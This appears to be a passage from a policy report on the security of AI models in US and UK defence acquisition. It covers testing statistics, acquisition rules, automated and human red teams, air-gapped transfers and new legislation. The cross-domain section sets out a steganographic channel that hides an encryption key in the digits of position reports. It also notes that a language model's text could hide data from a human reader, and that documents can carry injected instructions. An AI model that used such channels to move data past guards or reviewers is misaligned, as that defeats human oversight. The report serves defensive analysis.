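The protections that remain valid all treat the model as an untrusted component. This is a strong practical reason to rely on isolation, access rules and monitors for security, in addition to the difficulty of proving anything about a large network. Proofs about the surrounding code still need upkeep when that code changes, as the work on seL4 showed. The classification label on the weights may also change if the supplier added more highly classified training data.

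The lost evidence is hard to rebuild, because even a test on 2,000 pictures may not show whether a new detector is better than the old one. Suppose the old detector gets 100 pictures wrong and the new one gets 90 wrong, with 30 errors in common. The new detector then corrects 70 old mistakes and makes 60 new ones. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven among the 130 pictures on which they disagree would occur about four times in ten, so the test is weak evidence of an improvement. The 60 new mistakes are also the more dangerous ones for soldiers, who have learned when to distrust the old detector but have no experience of the new one's failures.

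Rare errors need far larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a detector mistakes a marked ambulance for a military lorry less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 ambulance pictures with no failures. They can replay stored pictures overnight, but if they use the same 3,000 for every version, developers will gradually tune the model to them and the score will stop predicting performance on new pictures. Testing therefore requires a continuing supply of new pictures, taken in the theatre and weather where the detector will be used.

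US acquisition rules do not yet specify when a changed model needs this treatment. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary targeting system and, for comparison, a conventional flight-planning program through the rules of the Department's software pathway. They rated the guidance on five concerns. Only testing got the top rating, and that depended on supplementary guidance that a programme office has to find for itself. Data governance, traceability, lifecycle management and human oversight were rated as partly covered. The ordinary rules were generally adequate for the flight planner.

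Two of the gaps identified in the study affect security. The rules did not require a record linking a fielded release to its training data, weights and software build, so an investigator might be unable to tell whether a wrong target came from a hacked program, poisoned training data or a compromised model. The rules also set no clear triggers for retraining or a new authorisation when performance declines. A programme office could therefore approve a new model as an ordinary software update, a risk termed "procedural flattening" in the study. One analyst did all the rating, the programme was imaginary, and the documents were those available in November 2025, so the study shows where the rules are vague but not how often programmes go wrong.

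The September instruction closes part of this gap. For each AI capability, programmes must now set measurable benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. The rule on recording models and datasets covers those used to generate or test software, so it suits a coding assistant better than a target detector, whose training data matters most. The instruction also does not specify how far a benchmark score may fall before the model must be withdrawn. A programme could settle this in advance by requiring the full test set after any change of weights, and a return to the authorising official after any new tool, new data source or stricter label.

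### Red teams for the model

Attacking a model takes different skills from guessing an administrator's password. Hochenberg reports that the Army's software centre has built ARGUS, an automated attack tool that runs more than 1,000 tests on a language model before deployment, looking for prompt injection, bias and harmful content. Its "enforce mode" blocks malicious prompts and outputs while soldiers use the model.

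ARGUS is automatic, so the Army can rerun it on every new version of a model that changes often. But a fixed set of attacks tests resistance only to those attacks, and an enemy intelligence service would invent others. A model that passes 1,000 tests should still go on to a human red team.

DARPA's SABER programme, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to create such a team for weapons and vehicles. It concentrates on autonomous ground and air systems that the armed forces expect to field soon, and combines four kinds of attack: physical changes to the scene, inputs designed to fool a model, ordinary hacking, and electronic warfare. Each attack can open the way for another. An enemy might jam a drone's satellite signal so that it has to navigate by camera, then lay out painted panels that mislead the camera. The radio and the image model could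 each pass separate laboratory tests, and the drone could still be vulnerable to this combined attack.

The programme's methods and trained people would outlast its findings about any one vehicle's detector, which go out of date quickly, like any other evidence about a model's weights. Preparing a field exercise with real vehicles also takes far longer than a supplier takes to ship a new model. It therefore makes sense to run automated attacks on every version and save the field team for major changes and for the protections around the model, where its findings stay valid longer.

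### Behind the air gap

Secrecy slows all of these checks. The Department keeps its unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks apart, and the most sensitive have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. A supplier usually develops on an unclassified network, so each update has to be transferred to a classified one.

A cross-domain solution is a device that moves data between networks of different secrecy. A typical one takes the incoming file apart, checks every field against a list of permitted values, discards anything it does not recognise, checks the security label, and builds a new file on the other side. Where data should flow only to the more secret network, engineers can add a data diode, hardware that transmits in one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and just a sensor at the other. ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution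 as a Service Policy* reports that the Army now offers cross-domain transfers as a cloud service. One Army agency provides the service, a governance committee approves each use, and users must meet the "raise the bar" requirements, the NSA's stricter design rules for these devices.

Data moving up to a more classified network may contain an attack. The guard can reject a malformed picture, but a captured document that hides an instruction for a language model can pass because its format is valid. Data moving down may contain a secret, even in a strict format. Suppose the guard allows only position reports with a ten-digit grid reference, which is accurate to a metre. A malicious program on the Secret side can alter the last digit of each coordinate, shifting a vehicle's reported position by at most nine metres along each axis. That gives 100 possible values, or about 6.6 bits, in each report,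 so 39 reports can carry a 256-bit encryption key past the guard. Rounding positions to ten metres closes this channel but makes the reports less useful for aiming artillery. Free text from a language model has far more room for hidden data, so an assistant's answers should go down only after a person has read them, and even a careful reader may miss a code in the choice of words.

Updates for an isolated network often travel on a disc. Staff scan the release before carrying it across, then check its signature and scan it again inside. The public key for checking the signature has to arrive separately, or an attacker who swaps the disc can swap the key too. If the courier goes once a month, a program with weekly releases runs up to four versions behind. An enemy who reads about a repaired flaw on the open internet has those weeks to exploit it if he can reach the network. Isolation makes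 that hard, but the Stuxnet worm got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant on removable drives.

Continuous authorisation suffers most in this setting because it relies on feedback. The logs that show how a release behaves are secret, so the supplier's engineers may never see them. If a detector misses launchers under snow and the pictures are SECRET, uncleared developers may learn only that "performance drops in winter". The Army can put cleared engineers inside the secure building or, once it knows what causes the fault, make unclassified pictures that reproduce it. Developers also lose some tools in this setting, because the September instruction forbids them to put non-public code or documents into an AI service unless it runs on the Department's own systems and the Department has approved it.

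There are also too few people to do the testing. The Fast Track depends on outside assessors, and GovCIO Media & Research reports that finding independent ones with the capacity and clearances to examine classified software remains a bottleneck. This shortage will create pressure to accept cleared assessors who have commercial ties to the supplier, which would defeat the purpose of independent assessment.

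Testers usually cannot publish what they find, as with GAO's unnamed weapons and the Army's tests of NGC2. Civilian software improves partly because researchers publish flaws, so that everyone using the same component can repair it. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's flaw secret until its owners have fixed it, particularly when testing a patch takes months. But if other programme offices are not told either, as GAO found was often the case, the next programme can buy the same flaw. The Department could share findings between offices on its Secret network, and publish yearly totals that name no system, without helping an enemy much.

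### What US and UK rules demand

Congress has begun to write requirements for AI security into law. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the Department until mid-June 2026 to produce a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems. The policy must cover threats specific to models, including tampering with weights, prompt injection, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the Department. Section 1533 creates a team to assess models across the Department, with an assessment framework due in 2027 and reviews of major systems to follow.

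The September instruction covers some of this, since it requires approved AI services to allow auditing and bars their suppliers from training outside models on government data. But its rules on AI refer developers to an existing guide to cybersecurity risk and do not mention the policy that Congress ordered, so they are weak evidence that the policy is in force. The requirements for companies face another obstacle, because Congress wanted them to build on existing schemes such as CMMC where possible. The Department has halted the outside certification that would have checked companies' promises to comply with CMMC.

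The United Kingdom relies on internal policy. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI from planning to retirement and treats security as one part of dependability, along with safety, reliability, legality and ethics. It works mainly by assigning personal responsibility. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, teams assess the ethical risk of each project, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. In 2023, the ministry had already begun replacing its old accreditation for cybersecurity in general, which was similar to the authorisation to operate, with Secure by Design, an approach that makes each programme's leaders responsible for its security risk throughout its life.

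The American law is more specific about attacks on models and sets deadlines that Congress can enforce through hearings and budgets. The British directive is clearer about who answers for a system. Lugo and Davis found the American pathway vague on this point because it requires no fixed proof of human oversight before development starts. However, the British arrangement makes a programme leader responsible for both the schedule and the security risk, which gives the leader a reason to judge the risk small. The American arrangement was designed to avoid this problem. An authorising official outside the programme, such as Chiulli, has no delivery date to meet and can write that the platform is "very high risk".
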